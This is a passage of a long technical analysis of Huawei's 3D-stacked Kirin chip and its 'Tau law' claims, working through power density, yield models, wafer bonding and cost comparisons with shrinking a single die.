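Zhou sees this pattern as confirmation that moving data uses the energy, since the blocks that move the most data gained the most. But the same blocks also benefit most from running many units slowly, which would save power on any chip with room for the extra units. The pattern therefore fits Huawei's explanation but doesn't rule out the other one. Testing a flat chip with the same number of NPU cores on a larger die would separate the two effects, though Huawei would have had to pay for the extra area.

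### Keeping hot circuits apart

Huawei's second answer is the chip's layout. Its designers avoided folding high-power circuits, kept the hottest subsystems apart and put the hottest of all where heat escapes most easily, according to 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026), another Chinese report on the paper. They also staggered high-power blocks on the two layers so that their hot spots do not line up.

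These are sensible choices. Critics were most worried about stacking busy logic on busy logic, and Huawei avoided doing so in the hottest places. One of the two dies also holds mostly memory, which generally produces less heat per unit of area. Kirin 2026 is therefore evidence that a careful designer can build a stack that stays within a phone's limits, but much weaker evidence that two layers of hot logic would do so.

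Keeping hot blocks apart can also conflict with the purpose of folding, because separating two busy, closely connected circuits lengthens the wire between them again. As Huawei folds more of each chip, it will have fewer places to put hot circuits.

He also argues, by Zhou's account, that a stack can have a lower power density by volume than a flat chip, because the heat is spread over several layers. This argument is weaker because the layers are only micrometres apart and lose their heat through a shared surface. Power per square millimetre of that surface is therefore a better guide to temperature than power per cubic millimetre of the stack.

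*韬定律，细节再公开* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), said that lower total power had made cooling easier but that getting heat out of the lower layer remained a problem. Bernstein's analysts raised the heat objection in May. By October, Bernstein had called the chip an underestimated breakthrough but still listed heat among the challenges of mass production, according to IT之家.

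### When less power still means more heat per square millimetre

A block can use less power than before and still become harder to cool if its footprint shrinks faster than its power. If p is the fraction by which power falls and a is the fraction by which footprint falls, then

new power density ÷ old power density = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − a).

The ratio is below 1 only when p is larger than a. Power has to fall by more than area.

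The digital signal processor (DSP), which handles tasks such as audio and images, failed this test in the first folded chip. Its power fell by 25 percent and its area by 40 percent, so the ratio is

0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25.

Huawei's own figure is a 24 percent rise, and rounding probably accounts for the difference. The DSP used a quarter less energy for the same work, but each square millimetre had to shed about a quarter more heat. This result is the clearest confirmation of the critics' reasoning.

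Huawei says it has fixed the problem in the DSP for its next chip, Kirin 2027. The redesigned DSP uses 47 percent less power than the original flat one and has a lower power density. For both to be true, it must take up more than 53 percent of the flat DSP's area. If it is 40 percent smaller than the flat DSP, as the first folded version was, its power density would be about 12 percent lower. Zhou reports He's conclusion that designers can control power density and that stacking does not inevitably raise it. The DSP result supports this, but it comes from test silicon for a chip that is not yet on sale.

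The CPU performance core is a closer call, and the answer depends on what Huawei's area figure covers. The July paper says the area fell to 62.5 percent of its old value. 经济观察报 describes this as the area of the chip, while TechSoda calls it "core die area". It cannot be the whole chip's footprint, because the new chip, at about 121 square millimetres, is only about 1 percent smaller than the previous generation's Kirin 9030S, at 122. ZeR0 (2026), in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*, a Chinese translation of the July paper, explains that Huawei added the table of test conditions to support its 41 percent claim for the performance core. The area figure therefore almost certainly describes that core too.

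On that reading, a 41 percent power cut gives

0.59 ÷ 0.625 ≈ 0.94,

a reduction in power density of about 6 percent. This agrees with the 5.6 percent that Huawei reports. The margin is small, because the core needed a power cut of at least 37.5 percent just to break even. Towson called the efficiency gain "a mandatory survival threshold", and for this core the threshold was only a few points below the result.

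The result also depends on the software. The core's power fell by 41 percent in Huawei's internal test but by only 23 percent on Geekbench 6, a widely used benchmark that imitates everyday tasks, according to Zhou. With the smaller saving,

0.77 ÷ 0.625 ≈ 1.23,

so power density rises by about 23 percent. Most coverage of the paper repeated only the 41 percent figure, which leaves the impression that the folded core is always easier to cool than the flat one.

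The table compares the blocks whose area is available or can be calculated. Every change is relative to the flat predecessor at equal performance.

| Block and test | Power | Footprint | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU at 29 TOPS | −66% | about +26% (calculated) | −73% |
| CPU core, Huawei's internal test | −41% | −37.5% | −5.6% |
| CPU core, Geekbench 6 | −23% | −37.5% | about +23% (calculated) |
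| DSP, first folded version | −25% | −40% | +24% |

If the NPU's power fell by 66 percent and its power density by 73 percent, its area must have grown by a factor of 0.34 ÷ 0.27, or about 1.26. The block with the best thermal result therefore takes up more room than before. In the two blocks that shrank, power density either fell slightly or rose. Huawei can still claim credit for the NPU, because moving other circuits to a second layer may have freed the space. But this result is not evidence that packing the same work into a smaller footprint makes a block cooler.

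Huawei kept the chip's footprint nearly unchanged and used the second layer to add circuits, so the chip's average power density rises only if its total power does. Critics often imagined a chip folded in half, with the same power in half the area. The main remaining concern is individual hot spots.

### What equal performance leaves out

Every saving described so far comes from comparing the chips at equal performance. Huawei lowered the new chip's voltage until it performed like the old one, then compared their power use. This is a fair way to measure efficiency, and it matches much of what phones do, such as playing a video or running a game capped at 60 frames per second, where extra speed has no use.

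Huawei advertises both a 41 percent power cut and a 13 percent higher top clock speed, but the chip achieves them at different settings and can't deliver both at once. To reach 3.1 gigahertz, the performance core goes back to its predecessor's 1.1 volts, which eliminates the voltage saving, according to *华为“韬定律”V2版正式发布，在AI算力领域将“大展拳脚”* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报).

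Huawei's figures allow a rough estimate of the core's power at full speed. After removing the effect of voltage, the equal-performance test left a factor of 0.88. If the clock was 9 percent slower in that test, removing that effect as well raises the factor to 0.97. The clock at full speed is 3.1 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 1.13 times as fast as the old one, so the new core's power is between

0.88 × 1.13 ≈ 0.99 and 0.97 × 1.13 ≈ 1.09

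times that of the old core at its own maximum. It draws about as much power as before, or up to a tenth more, in 62.5 percent of the area. Dividing by 0.625 gives a power density about 60 to 75 percent higher.

The estimate treats all power as dynamic and assumes that the core is equally busy on each tick, so the real value could differ somewhat. Only a very large error would turn an increase of that size into the 5.6 percent reduction that Huawei reports at equal performance. At full speed, the gap between the core's temperature and that of its surroundings would grow by less than 60 to 75 percent, because the core is a small part of the chip and much of its heat spreads into cooler silicon nearby.

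The NPU does better. It reaches 70 TOPS at full speed, 2.4 times the old maximum, with a voltage of 0.7 volts. Compared with the setting that delivers 29 TOPS, its power rises by a factor of

(70 ÷ 29) × (0.7 ÷ 0.55)² ≈ 3.9.

At the lower setting, the NPU used 34 percent of the old NPU's power, a saving of 66 percent. At the higher setting, it therefore uses about 1.3 times the old power, so the saving is lost. Its power density is then about 6 percent above that of the old NPU at full speed. It does 2.4 times as much work, which is a very good result for the extra power.

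He acknowledges the choice. The May paper had already warned that τ is "a time law, not a joule law". The September paper adds that a folded chip can use more power than a flat one if designers spend all the saved time on a faster clock. Kirin 2026's low power consumption therefore results from how Huawei chose to run it. In a passage near the paper's end that Zhou quotes, He says the measure of the law will be "not how fast folded stacks run, but how low they burn". Huawei's roadmap works against that aim by raising the performance core's clock to 5 gigahertz by 2031.

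Power figures also cannot replace temperature measurements. ChinaXiv's *“韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026), the preprint platform's own summary of the three papers, describes the September paper as including measurements of both temperature and power. The detailed accounts by 李 and Zhou give voltages, frequencies and power, but no temperatures. He rightly says that judging the risk requires knowing the temperature of the transistors and the location of hot spots, as well as the total heat. The 73 percent fall in the NPU's power density does not by itself show how hot the buried layer gets or which block reaches its limit first.

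The July measurements came from a test at 25 °C. A phone that is charging in a case in a warm room while running a game starts at a higher temperature and has less margin before it throttles. Equal-performance tests at room temperature don't show how quickly it would throttle.

The effect of the higher power density depends on how long it lasts. A core that runs at 3.1 gigahertz for a second while an app opens has little time to heat the rest of the phone. During a long game, the processor has to slow down anyway because the casing can shed only a few watts, and Huawei's efficiency gains return at the lower voltage. Heat is hardest to manage between these two cases, when a core runs at full speed long enough for its own hot spot to reach the temperature limit while the rest of the phone is still cool.

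## How stacking affects yield

Bernstein and other analysts named yield as a barrier because a stack has more ways to fail than a flat chip. Huawei has not published a yield for the Kirin 9050 Pro, but a simple model shows roughly how large the loss could be.

### A model of the loss

Dust and printing errors leave flaws scattered across a wafer. Engineers measure them by defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. If the flaws land at random, a die of area A on a process with defect density D has A × D of them on average. The chance that it has none is

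die yield = e^(−A × D)

where e is about 2.718. A stack needs two good dies and a good bond, so

stack yield = yield of one die × yield of the other × bonding yield.

Each die in the Kirin 9050 Pro measures about 1.21 square centimetres. The other two inputs here are assumptions: 0.5 fatal flaws per square centimetre and a bonding yield of 95 percent. They give

one die: e^(−1.21 × 0.5) ≈ 0.546

two dies: 0.546 × 0.546 ≈ 0.298

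two dies and the bond: 0.298 × 0.95 ≈ 0.283.

About 28 percent of stacks would work, compared with 55 percent of flat chips the same size. Out of 100 stacks, about 30 would have two good dies, 50 would have one good and one bad, and 20 would have two bad. Bonding would then ruin one or two of the 30.

Most of the loss therefore comes from using twice as much silicon. A single flat die of 2.42 square centimetres would have a yield of e^(−2.42 × 0.5) ≈ 0.30, the same as the pair before bonding. Cutting an existing chip in half and stacking the halves would reduce yield only through bonding losses, because the total area would not change. Huawei instead kept the footprint of its earlier chip and added a second die of the same size.

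Flaws tend to cluster, so the simple formula slightly underestimates yield. With moderate clustering (a parameter of 2 in the standard negative binomial formula), the yield of one die rises from 55 to 59 percent. The large flat die then yields 39 percent, and the stacked pair yields 35 percent. A cluster that spoils both halves of a flat die wastes only one chip, but stacked dies come from different wafers, whose clusters usually fall in different places, so two bad dies are more likely to spoil two chips.

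### What SMIC's yields might be

Defect density matters far more than bonding yield in this model, and SMIC's process makes a low defect density hard to reach. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Kirin 9030 that found its finest wires 32.5 nanometres apart. DUV machines need quadruple patterning to print wires that close together, while the equivalent wires on TSMC's N6 need only double patterning. The extra steps add masks and make the result more sensitive to small alignment errors. In December 2025, Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3 for the same reason, according to Tom's Hardware.

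Published yield figures are scarce and inconsistent. A press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, written the year before SMIC planned to start full-scale 5-nanometre production, forecast a yield of around 30 percent. In July 2025, Sohail relayed a tipster's much higher figure in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, and noted that others disputed it. Both reports probably refer to SMIC's N+3 process, despite the 5-nanometre label. For the older N+2 process, the research group Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 percent on the Kirin 9020, an unstacked chip of 1.37 square centimetres.

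Yield figures are comparable only for dies of the same size, and neither press figure comes with a die size. For both, the table uses an assumed size of 1.4 square centimetres, roughly that of the Kirin 9030. It converts each yield into a defect density, then uses that density to estimate the yield of a stack of two unsorted dies of 1.21 square centimetres each, with a 95 percent bonding yield.

| Basis | Flat-chip yield | Implied flaws per cm² | Resulting stack yield |
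|---|---|---|---|
| Press report on SemiWiki, "5 nm" | 30% | 0.86 | 12% |
| Sohail's tipster, low end, "5 nm" | 60% | 0.36 | 39% |
| Sohail's tipster, high end, "5 nm" | 70% | 0.25 | 51% |
| Epoch AI's assumption, N+2 | 70% | 0.26 | 51% |

The worked example's 0.5 flaws per square centimetre falls inside this range. Depending on which figure is right, between one in eight and one in two stacks would work. None of these figures comes from published factory data. The two highest agree, but one is a rumour and the other is a modelling assumption about an older process, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

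### Bonding whole wafers or single dies

A factory can avoid much of the loss by testing dies before it bonds them. In die-to-wafer bonding, it cuts up one wafer, throws away the bad dies and places the good ones on good positions on the other wafer. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, which He lists as a keyword of the July paper, every die joins the die facing it, good or bad.

Suppose two wafers hold 100 dies each, and about 55 on each wafer are good. Bonding the wafers whole produces about 30 pairs in which both dies are good, and 28 of those survive the bonding. Sorting the dies first and bonding only the good ones produces 55 good pairs, of which 52 survive. The same silicon would make 100 flat dies of twice the area, and about 30 of those would work. Stacking sorted dies therefore yields more working chips than making large flat dies, but Huawei loses that advantage because it bonds whole wafers.

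Huawei accepts this because a wafer-to-wafer machine aligns all the dies on two wafers at once. SemiAnalysis described placing dies separately as one of the slowest steps in the process, and said that placing them more accurately makes it slower.

Placing dies separately, the slower method, appears to be less precise than bonding whole wafers. *"Folding" the Wafer* (Jason, 2026), a blog post written with AI tools, compares imec demonstrations that reached a bond pitch of 2 micrometres with separately placed dies in 2024 and 0.25 micrometres with whole wafers in 2025. Kirin 2026 needs 1.5 micrometres in mass production, which is finer than the die-to-wafer demonstration achieved.

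Folding also makes it harder to sort good dies from bad before bonding. A factory can test a cache die on its own because the die does a complete job. When a designer splits one circuit between two dies, neither half can work normally until the factory bonds them. Engineers can add circuits to test each half separately, but these take up space and may miss faults that appear only when the halves run together. The needles that touch a die during testing can also scratch its surface, which has to be almost perfectly flat.

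If Huawei can test its wafers well enough, it can recover part of the loss by pairing wafers whose bad dies are in the same places. In the example, a perfect match would raise the yield of the pair from 30 to 55 percent. Randomly placed flaws will never match that well, so the method helps most with flaws that recur in the same positions, such as those near a wafer's edge.

### Whether export controls forced the choice

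B.W. Yang sees the same decision as a way around export controls. He says they restrict die-placing equipment more tightly than the wafer-to-wafer machines made by the Austrian company EV Group. He also writes in TechSoda that the third phase of China's state chip fund has helped two domestic toolmakers, Naura and Piotech, supply bonding equipment that supports the 1.5-micrometre pitch. If so, Huawei has some protection against losing access to EV Group's machines.

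Epoch AI's review of the equipment contradicts part of this argument. It lists both kinds of bonding machine as free of export controls, including the die-to-wafer machines made by the Dutch company Besi and the American company Applied Materials. Besi also appears to have kept its access to the Chinese market, since China's share of its revenue rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Those figures cover all of Besi's products and don't separate out hybrid bonders or sales to Huawei's suppliers.

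Yang may be thinking of restrictions that Epoch AI's table leaves out, such as rules aimed at particular buyers. But even with unrestricted access to both kinds of machine, Huawei would have had good reason to bond whole wafers because of the alignment its pitch requires. The controls may affect Huawei's stacks more when the TSVs are made. Epoch AI lists the tools that etch the holes as partly controlled and those that fill them with copper as controlled. Without the best tools for those steps, Huawei's suppliers could find it harder to improve yield or add a third layer.

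### What can go wrong in the bond

*Huawei’s Chip Breakthrough* (Lin, 2026) includes a list, written by Google's Gemini model, of manufacturing problems: misaligned connections, warped wafers, stress between materials and the need for very flat polishing. These problems are real, but Gemini was wrong that a misalignment of "even a few nanometers" makes a chip fail completely.

Huawei's own specification allows much more misalignment. In the May paper, He gives an alignment accuracy of under 0.5 micrometres, or 500 nanometres. Assuming the copper pads are half as wide as their pitch, each pad in Kirin 2026 is 0.75 micrometres wide. A shift of 0.5 micrometres would leave a third of that width touching the matching pad. At the 9-micrometre pitch of AMD's stacked cache, the same shift would leave almost 90 percent.

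SemiAnalysis described an experiment in which TSMC bonded test dies measuring 6 by 6 millimetres. As long as misalignment stayed below 0.5 micrometres, the bond yield was 98 percent and resistance changed little. Between 0.5 and 1 micrometre, the connections still worked, but resistance rose sharply in the worst tenth of the test structures. If the 98 percent applies to whole dies and failures grow with area, a die the size of the Kirin's would have a bonding yield of about 93 percent. That is close to the 95 percent in the example, although TSMC's test used separately placed dies and simple wiring.

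Huawei has less room for error in its next generation of chips. Test chips for Kirin 2027 have a pitch of 1 micrometre and more than 100 million vertical connections, according to TrendForce (2026). With pads 0.5 micrometres wide, a shift of the same distance would leave no overlap.

Wafers also change shape. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree of warming, so if two 300-millimetre wafers differ by one degree and their centres line up perfectly, their edges are about 0.4 micrometres apart. Finished wafers are also slightly bowed, because the copper wiring and insulation pull on the silicon beneath them. Flattening one against another stretches some areas more than others, which also misaligns them. Dies near the edge can therefore fail while those in the middle bond well.

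Polishing causes a different kind of fault. If it removes too much copper, facing pads may not meet during heating, and if it removes too little, the pads hold the two surfaces apart. Copper and insulation wear away at different rates, so areas with many pads can end up at a different height from areas with few.

The materials in the stack shrink by different amounts as it cools after bonding, and the resulting stress can crack the bond or peel it apart. A weak bond might pass its first test but fail in a customer's phone after many cycles of heating and cooling, and such failures are not included in factory yield.

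Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0*, an article on imec's plans for layered chips, stresses that manufacturers must check each layer during production to keep losses from compounding. If a factory finds a badly polished wafer before bonding, it saves the good wafer that would have been joined to it, whereas each stack that fails after bonding wastes two finished dies.

A single bonding yield of 95 percent does not reflect any of these differences. *YAP+* (2025), a paper that models hybrid-bonding yield, criticises earlier models for omitting the bonding process or treating its yield as a fixed number. Its own model accounts for the arrangement of the pads, because a broken signal connection does more harm than a broken spare.

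### What the spare connections can repair

Huawei guards against bonding faults by building in more connections than the chip needs. Only about 6 million of Kirin 2026's 50 million vertical connections carry signals. If all 6 million had to work, fewer than about one connection in 117 million could fail for 95 percent of chips to pass. If each signal had two connections and needed only one, about one in 11,000 could fail for the same share of chips to pass. A bonding yield close to 100 percent is therefore believable even if many individual connections fail.

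The calculation assumes that connections fail independently, but those around a trapped particle fail together. A particle that left a gap 100 micrometres across would disconnect about 3,500 pads at Kirin 2026's pitch, and a spare beside the original connection would fail with it. Spares help against such gaps only if designers place them far enough away, which makes the wires longer.

He's May paper gives a TSV failure rate below 100 per million and a repair rate of 99.9 percent. If the repair rate is the share of failed TSVs that the chip can replace, at most one TSV in 10 million remains broken. A chip with 100,000 TSVs, an assumed number, could have about ten failures before repair, but 99 percent of such chips would have no broken TSVs afterward. Without repair, almost none of the chips would work, so the design depends on spare TSVs.

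The paper's yield of "~100% with smart redundancy" also refers to connections, not finished chips. The figure appears in a sentence about bond pitch, alignment and TSV size, but the summary box lists it with no indication of what it covers.

A spare connection cannot replace a broken transistor. Even with perfect bonding, the yield in the worked example would rise only from 28 to 30 percent, because the other 70 percent of stacks have at least one bad die. To work around defects within a die, chipmakers build spare rows into memory, and they can switch off a faulty processor core and sell the chip as a slower model. Such repairs could raise the Kirin's yield considerably, but Huawei's figures for bonds and TSVs do not measure them.

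### When two good dies do not match

Two flawless dies can still make a bad chip when stacked. In the May paper, He writes that the wafers in a stack may come from different production batches and sometimes from different manufacturing processes. Their transistors and wires therefore vary more in speed than those on a single wafer. He classes this as an open problem, and Futurum listed it among the risks in its generally favourable assessment.

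The mismatch is a bigger problem for a folded circuit because its signals cross between fast and slow layers within one clock cycle. If a signal arrives too late, the manufacturer can lower the clock speed and still sell the chip. But a signal that arrives too early can overwrite a value that the receiving circuit has not finished storing. Slowing the clock does not fix that, so the chip may be useless. Designers can protect a stack of two finished blocks more easily because they can add timing margin at the boundary between them.

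Kirin 2026 can adjust its clock timing after manufacturing. Huawei says this adds more than 5 percent to performance, and it may also save some stacks that would otherwise fail because their layers run at different speeds. Pairing wafers of similar speed would also reduce these failures. The simple yield model leaves them out, so it overestimates the yield of a folded chip.

### Whether a higher yield than before is plausible

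He Tingbo said in June that Kirin 2026 was already yielding slightly better than its predecessor. Under the model, if Kirin 2026 has twice the silicon and perfect bonding, the density of fatal flaws would have to fall by about half for it to match the older chip's yield.

That may overstate the difficulty. A flaw in an empty part of a die does no harm, and Huawei reports a density gain of only 54 percent from the second layer. If the vulnerable area also grew by 54 percent, the density of fatal flaws would have to fall by about 35 percent to compensate. SMIC has had another year to improve N+3, which could account for some of that drop. The teardown found mostly cache and input-output circuits on the lower die, which may also help because cache has spare rows that make it easier to repair than processor logic.

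Her claim is therefore possible, but it requires a large improvement in manufacturing, extensive repair, or both. It would also be easier to meet if the earlier chip's yield was poor. Without a yield percentage or a definition of which chips count as good, outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations apply. TechNode (2026) reported that the chip debuted in a tri-folding phone, the Mate XT 2 Ultimate. That choice would make sense for a chip in short supply, but it is only indirect evidence about yield.

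## Whether stacking two dies can be cheaper than shrinking one

A factory pays for every stack it attempts, but Huawei can sell phones only with the ones that work. The cost of a working stack is therefore

cost = (upper die + lower die + bonding and thinning + testing) ÷ stack yield.

SMIC does not publish its price for an N+3 wafer, so the dollar figures below are round assumptions for comparing the costs. A wafer holds about 520 dies the size of the Kirin 9050 Pro's, so if a finished wafer costs $10,000, each die costs about $19. The other assumed costs are $1,500 to bond a pair of wafers, thin them and add the TSVs, and $1 per die for testing. The table uses the 28 percent stack yield from the earlier worked example, which assumed 0.5 fatal flaws per square centimetre.

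| Item | Cost per stack attempted | Cost per working stack |
|---|---|---|
| Upper die | $19 | $68 |
| Lower die | $19 | $68 |
| Bonding, thinning and TSVs | $3 | $10 |
| Testing | $2 | $7 |
| Total | $43 | $153 |

Silicon makes up almost 90 percent of the cost of each attempted stack, and low yield multiplies the total by about 3.5. Bonding is the new and difficult step, but if it were free, a working stack would cost only $10 less. Halving the defect density would cut the cost of a working stack from $153 to $84.

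The table leaves out design and mask costs. Each die needs its own set of masks (the stencils for printing its layers), and engineers have to fold circuits with immature software. If these costs added $200 million, they would come to $10 per chip over 20 million chips, but $100 per chip over 2 million.

### The same circuits on one layer

An ordinary Kirin of the same footprint would cost about $37 under these assumptions, a quarter as much as the stack. But it would also hold fewer circuits. The second layer doubled the silicon in a given footprint and, by Huawei's count, raised density by 54 percent, so each transistor now takes up

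2 ÷ 1.54 ≈ 1.30

times as much silicon as before. The performance core gives a similar result. Its footprint fell to 62.5 percent of the old core's, which over two layers makes at most 125 percent of the old area. TechSoda suggested that the smaller core would make manufacturing easier, but a factory has to pay for both layers. Critics are right that the chip uses much more silicon. Its two dies come to about 242 square millimetres, or 1.7 times the 140 that Ahmad and Wagner give for the Kirin 9030. For the same circuits, the increase is closer to 25 or 30 percent.

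That penalty should shrink as Huawei folds more of the chip. Epoch AI points out that two full layers could hold at most about 310 million transistors per square millimetre, twice the flat chip's 155 million, and that Huawei plans to reach 292 million by 2030. At that density, each transistor would need only about 6 percent more silicon than on a flat chip.

Huawei could also have fitted 54 percent more circuits on a single layer by enlarging the die to about 186 square millimetres. The next table compares the options at two defect densities.

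| Chip | Cost at 0.5 flaws per cm² | Cost at 0.25 flaws per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Flat die, 121 mm² | $37 | $27 |
| Flat die, 186 mm², with 54% more circuits | $79 | $50 |
| Stack of two 121 mm² dies | $153 | $84 |

The larger flat die, at 186 square millimetres, provides the extra circuits for a little over half the cost of the stack, so saving money on silicon is not a good reason to fold a phone chip. Huawei's reasons have to be the shorter wires, the lower power they allow and the space saved inside the phone. The flat die would be a third larger than the Kirin 9030, and many of its wires would be longer.

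Stacking also takes more factory capacity. At the higher density of flaws, one N+3 wafer yields about 285 working flat chips of 121 square millimetres, while two wafers yield about 147 working stacks, or 74 per wafer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make its Ascend 950 and 960 AI chips on N+3 as well, so if capacity is short, the more folded phone chips Huawei makes, the fewer other chips it can make. Any shortage may ease, since Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the foundry group Hua Hong at the government's direction.

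### Why N+3 wafers are expensive

The best public evidence on N+3's cost is SemiAnalysis's June teardown of the unstacked Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner compared the chip with the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. They put SMIC's N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and N6 at 107.7 million, so N+3 is about 5 percent denser.

SMIC reaches that density with much more work per wafer. The teardown points to a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning, in which a machine first prints widely spaced temporary lines. The factory coats the sides of these lines with a thin film and then removes the lines, leaving two lines of film for each one printed. Repeating the process gives four. For the transistors' fins (the upright strips of silicon that carry current), SMIC appears to start with lines 128 nanometres apart and finish with lines 32 nanometres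 apart.

The finest wires also need this treatment. The wires in the next two levels are spaced 38 and 40 nanometres apart, which double patterning can still produce. Each extra cycle of coating and etching takes time and adds to the wafer's cost.

Ahmad and Wagner say this extra work makes N+3 less mature and more expensive than N6. N6 is several generations old, so Huawei is paying more than TSMC's customers do for a density that its main competitors have already surpassed. When Huawei stacks two N+3 dies, it pays that higher price for each one.

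### What another shrink would cost

The same difficulty also makes shrinking a die more expensive. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, 22 percent more than N+3. This would probably push two more levels of wiring towards quadruple patterning. An N+5 process could reach 163.6 million, 44 percent more than N+3, but SMIC might have to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. They expect N+5 to match the density of some leading processes "through a much more expensive route".

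Folding has already given Huawei a 54 percent gain in density, though only per unit of footprint. In her September paper, He says that the previous three years of shrinking raised density by about as much. A stack can make sense even if it is expensive, because SMIC has no single-layer process that offers the same density.

Suppose SMIC developed a finer process that fitted the stack's circuits onto a single die of 121 square millimetres. If it had the same 0.5 flaws per square centimetre as N+3, the cost model suggests that stacking would be cheaper only if the finer process's wafers cost more than about $43,000 each. That threshold would fall to about $23,000 with 1 flaw per square centimetre, and to about $12,000 with 1.5.

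So if SMIC could shrink its transistors that far without a large loss of yield, shrinking would be clearly cheaper than stacking, even at twice the price per wafer. Stacking would be cheaper only if the next shrink reduced yield sharply. That is possible, because each additional patterning step could ruin the wafer, but no one has shown that the loss would be large enough.

Comparisons with TSMC are less useful for judging Huawei's decision. Epoch AI is very likely right that a stack with density equivalent to 1.4 nanometres would still have a lower yield and cost more than a flat 1.4-nanometre chip, since the stack needs two difficult dies where TSMC needs one. But TSMC can't sell Huawei that chip, and Huawei can't buy the EUV machines it would need to have one made in China. Huawei can choose between a stack, a larger flat die, a harder version of multi-patterning, and another year with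 roughly the same processor.

TSMC's costs matter more for whether anyone will copy Huawei. A company that can order finer chips from TSMC has little reason to stack two N+3-class dies, and it could stack TSMC's denser dies if it wanted to. He argues in the May paper that shrinking no longer saves anyone money, because EUV equipment now dominates the cost of a leading-edge wafer and the cost per transistor is flat or rising. This may well encourage more stacking across the industry, but it does not make Huawei's version cheap.

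### Huawei's claim of a 30 percent saving

Sohail's coverage of the May speech, *Huawei Adopts “LogicFolding Design” Technology For Its Future Kirin Chipsets*, credited Huawei with a much stronger claim, that it expected the new design to cut costs by 30 percent. He did not say what the reduction was measured against.

Huawei's papers don't give the missing baseline. The May paper calls the roadmap "economically viable" in cost terms and the September paper repeats the phrase, but neither gives a percentage. Silicon Semiconductor's account of the speech says Huawei claimed to improve power, performance, density and cost together, but it doesn't include a cost figure either. The May paper does report a 30 percent reduction in wire length on one core, so someone may have confused that number with a cost figure. Huawei may also have given the cost figure in the speech and left it out of the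 papers.

The claim would mean very different things depending on the baseline:

| If the baseline is | What a 30% saving would require |
|---|---|
| A flat Kirin of the same footprint | Each die would have to cost 65% less, even with perfect yield and free bonding |
| The flat chip's cost per transistor | Working silicon would have to cost about 46% less per square millimetre, before any bonding costs |
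| A future chip with the same density on one layer | That chip would have to cost about 1.4 times as much as the stack |

A 65 percent fall in one year is not credible for a process that was already in production. A 46 percent fall would need a very large improvement in yield. Of the three comparisons, only the one with a future single-layer chip doesn't need an extraordinary fall in SMIC's costs. It would also fit Huawei's argument that folding replaces another round of shrinking. But nobody has made that chip, so the saving is a forecast that outsiders can't check.

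Sohail was doubtful as well, because Huawei would still depend on DUV multi-patterning, though he thought the new design would probably save something.

### Using an older process for the lower die

A more convincing way for Huawei to reduce the cost is to make only one of the two dies on its best process. The May paper says the wafers in a stack sometimes come from different processes. An older process needs fewer patterning steps and usually produces fewer defects, so it improves both of the largest terms in the model.

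Suppose the lower die's wafer costs $5,000 and has 0.25 flaws per square centimetre, while the upper die's wafer still costs $10,000 and has 0.5. The cheaper wafer alone reduces the cost of a working stack from $153 to $119. The lower flaw rate reduces it further to about $88, close to the $79 for the large flat die. If a finer process had 1 flaw per square centimetre, the stack would now be cheaper than a shrunken die once the finer wafers cost more than about $13,000, down from $23,000.

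How much Huawei can save by stacking depends on what it puts on the lower die. Downing reported that the teardown of the Kirin 9050 Pro found mostly cache and input-output circuits there. In leading-edge chips, these circuits are good candidates for an older process because cache has almost stopped shrinking from one TSMC generation to the next.

Ahmad and Wagner found, however, that cache on SMIC's processes shrank by about 19 percent from N+2 to N+3, nearly as much as logic, because N+2's memory cells were unusually large. Moving cache back to N+2 would make it about 23 percent bigger, so an N+2 wafer has to be at least 19 percent cheaper before Huawei saves anything on the silicon. N+2's better yield would still help.

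The bonding can also use older equipment. Huawei reached the 1.5-micrometre pitch on "40-nm tooling", according to He's September paper, meaning tools from a manufacturing generation well over a decade old. A factory may have paid for such machines long ago, which supports the model's low bonding cost. Finer pitches may need newer tools, but even doubling the bonding cost would add only $10 to the $153 stack.

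### When stacking has paid off before

Caixin blamed heat and cost for the failure of Intel's Lakefield, but the digest of its analysis gives no figures for either. Lakefield sold in small numbers, so Intel had to spread the design costs over few chips. Lakefield's high cost may therefore have been partly a result of its failure.

Intel's Lakefield is partly a warning for Huawei. Intel stacked a 10-nanometre processor die on a 22-nanometre base die, saving money by using an older process for the base. The chip still did not succeed when laptop makers could buy ordinary flat processors instead, including from Intel. Huawei's phone division does not have as good an alternative.

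AMD's stacked cache shows that customers will pay extra when a stack gives them something they want. In November 2024, AMD launched the Ryzen 7 9800X3D, which has the extra cache, at $479. The Ryzen 7 9700X, which also has eight cores but lacks the extra cache, had launched at $359 three months earlier. The cache does not account for the whole $120 difference, because the chips also have different power limits, but games benefit greatly from the cache and many buyers chose the more expensive chip.

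It is easier for AMD to profit from stacking than for Huawei. TSMC can test AMD's processor and cache dies before bonding them, so a bad cache die doesn't have to ruin a good processor. AMD can also sell the processor dies without the cache if demand for the stacked version is weak. Huawei can do neither, because it bonds whole wafers and splits each folded circuit across both layers. Its second layer therefore has to add more value than AMD's cache does, or Huawei has to accept a lower profit.

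### Whether phone prices reveal the cost

A phone's price depends on too many other things to show whether its processor is expensive. The Kirin 9050 Pro first appeared in a tri-folding phone, whose screens and hinges cost far more than those of an ordinary model. Huawei also sets the price according to what buyers will pay, and it can accept a smaller margin to cover an expensive chip.

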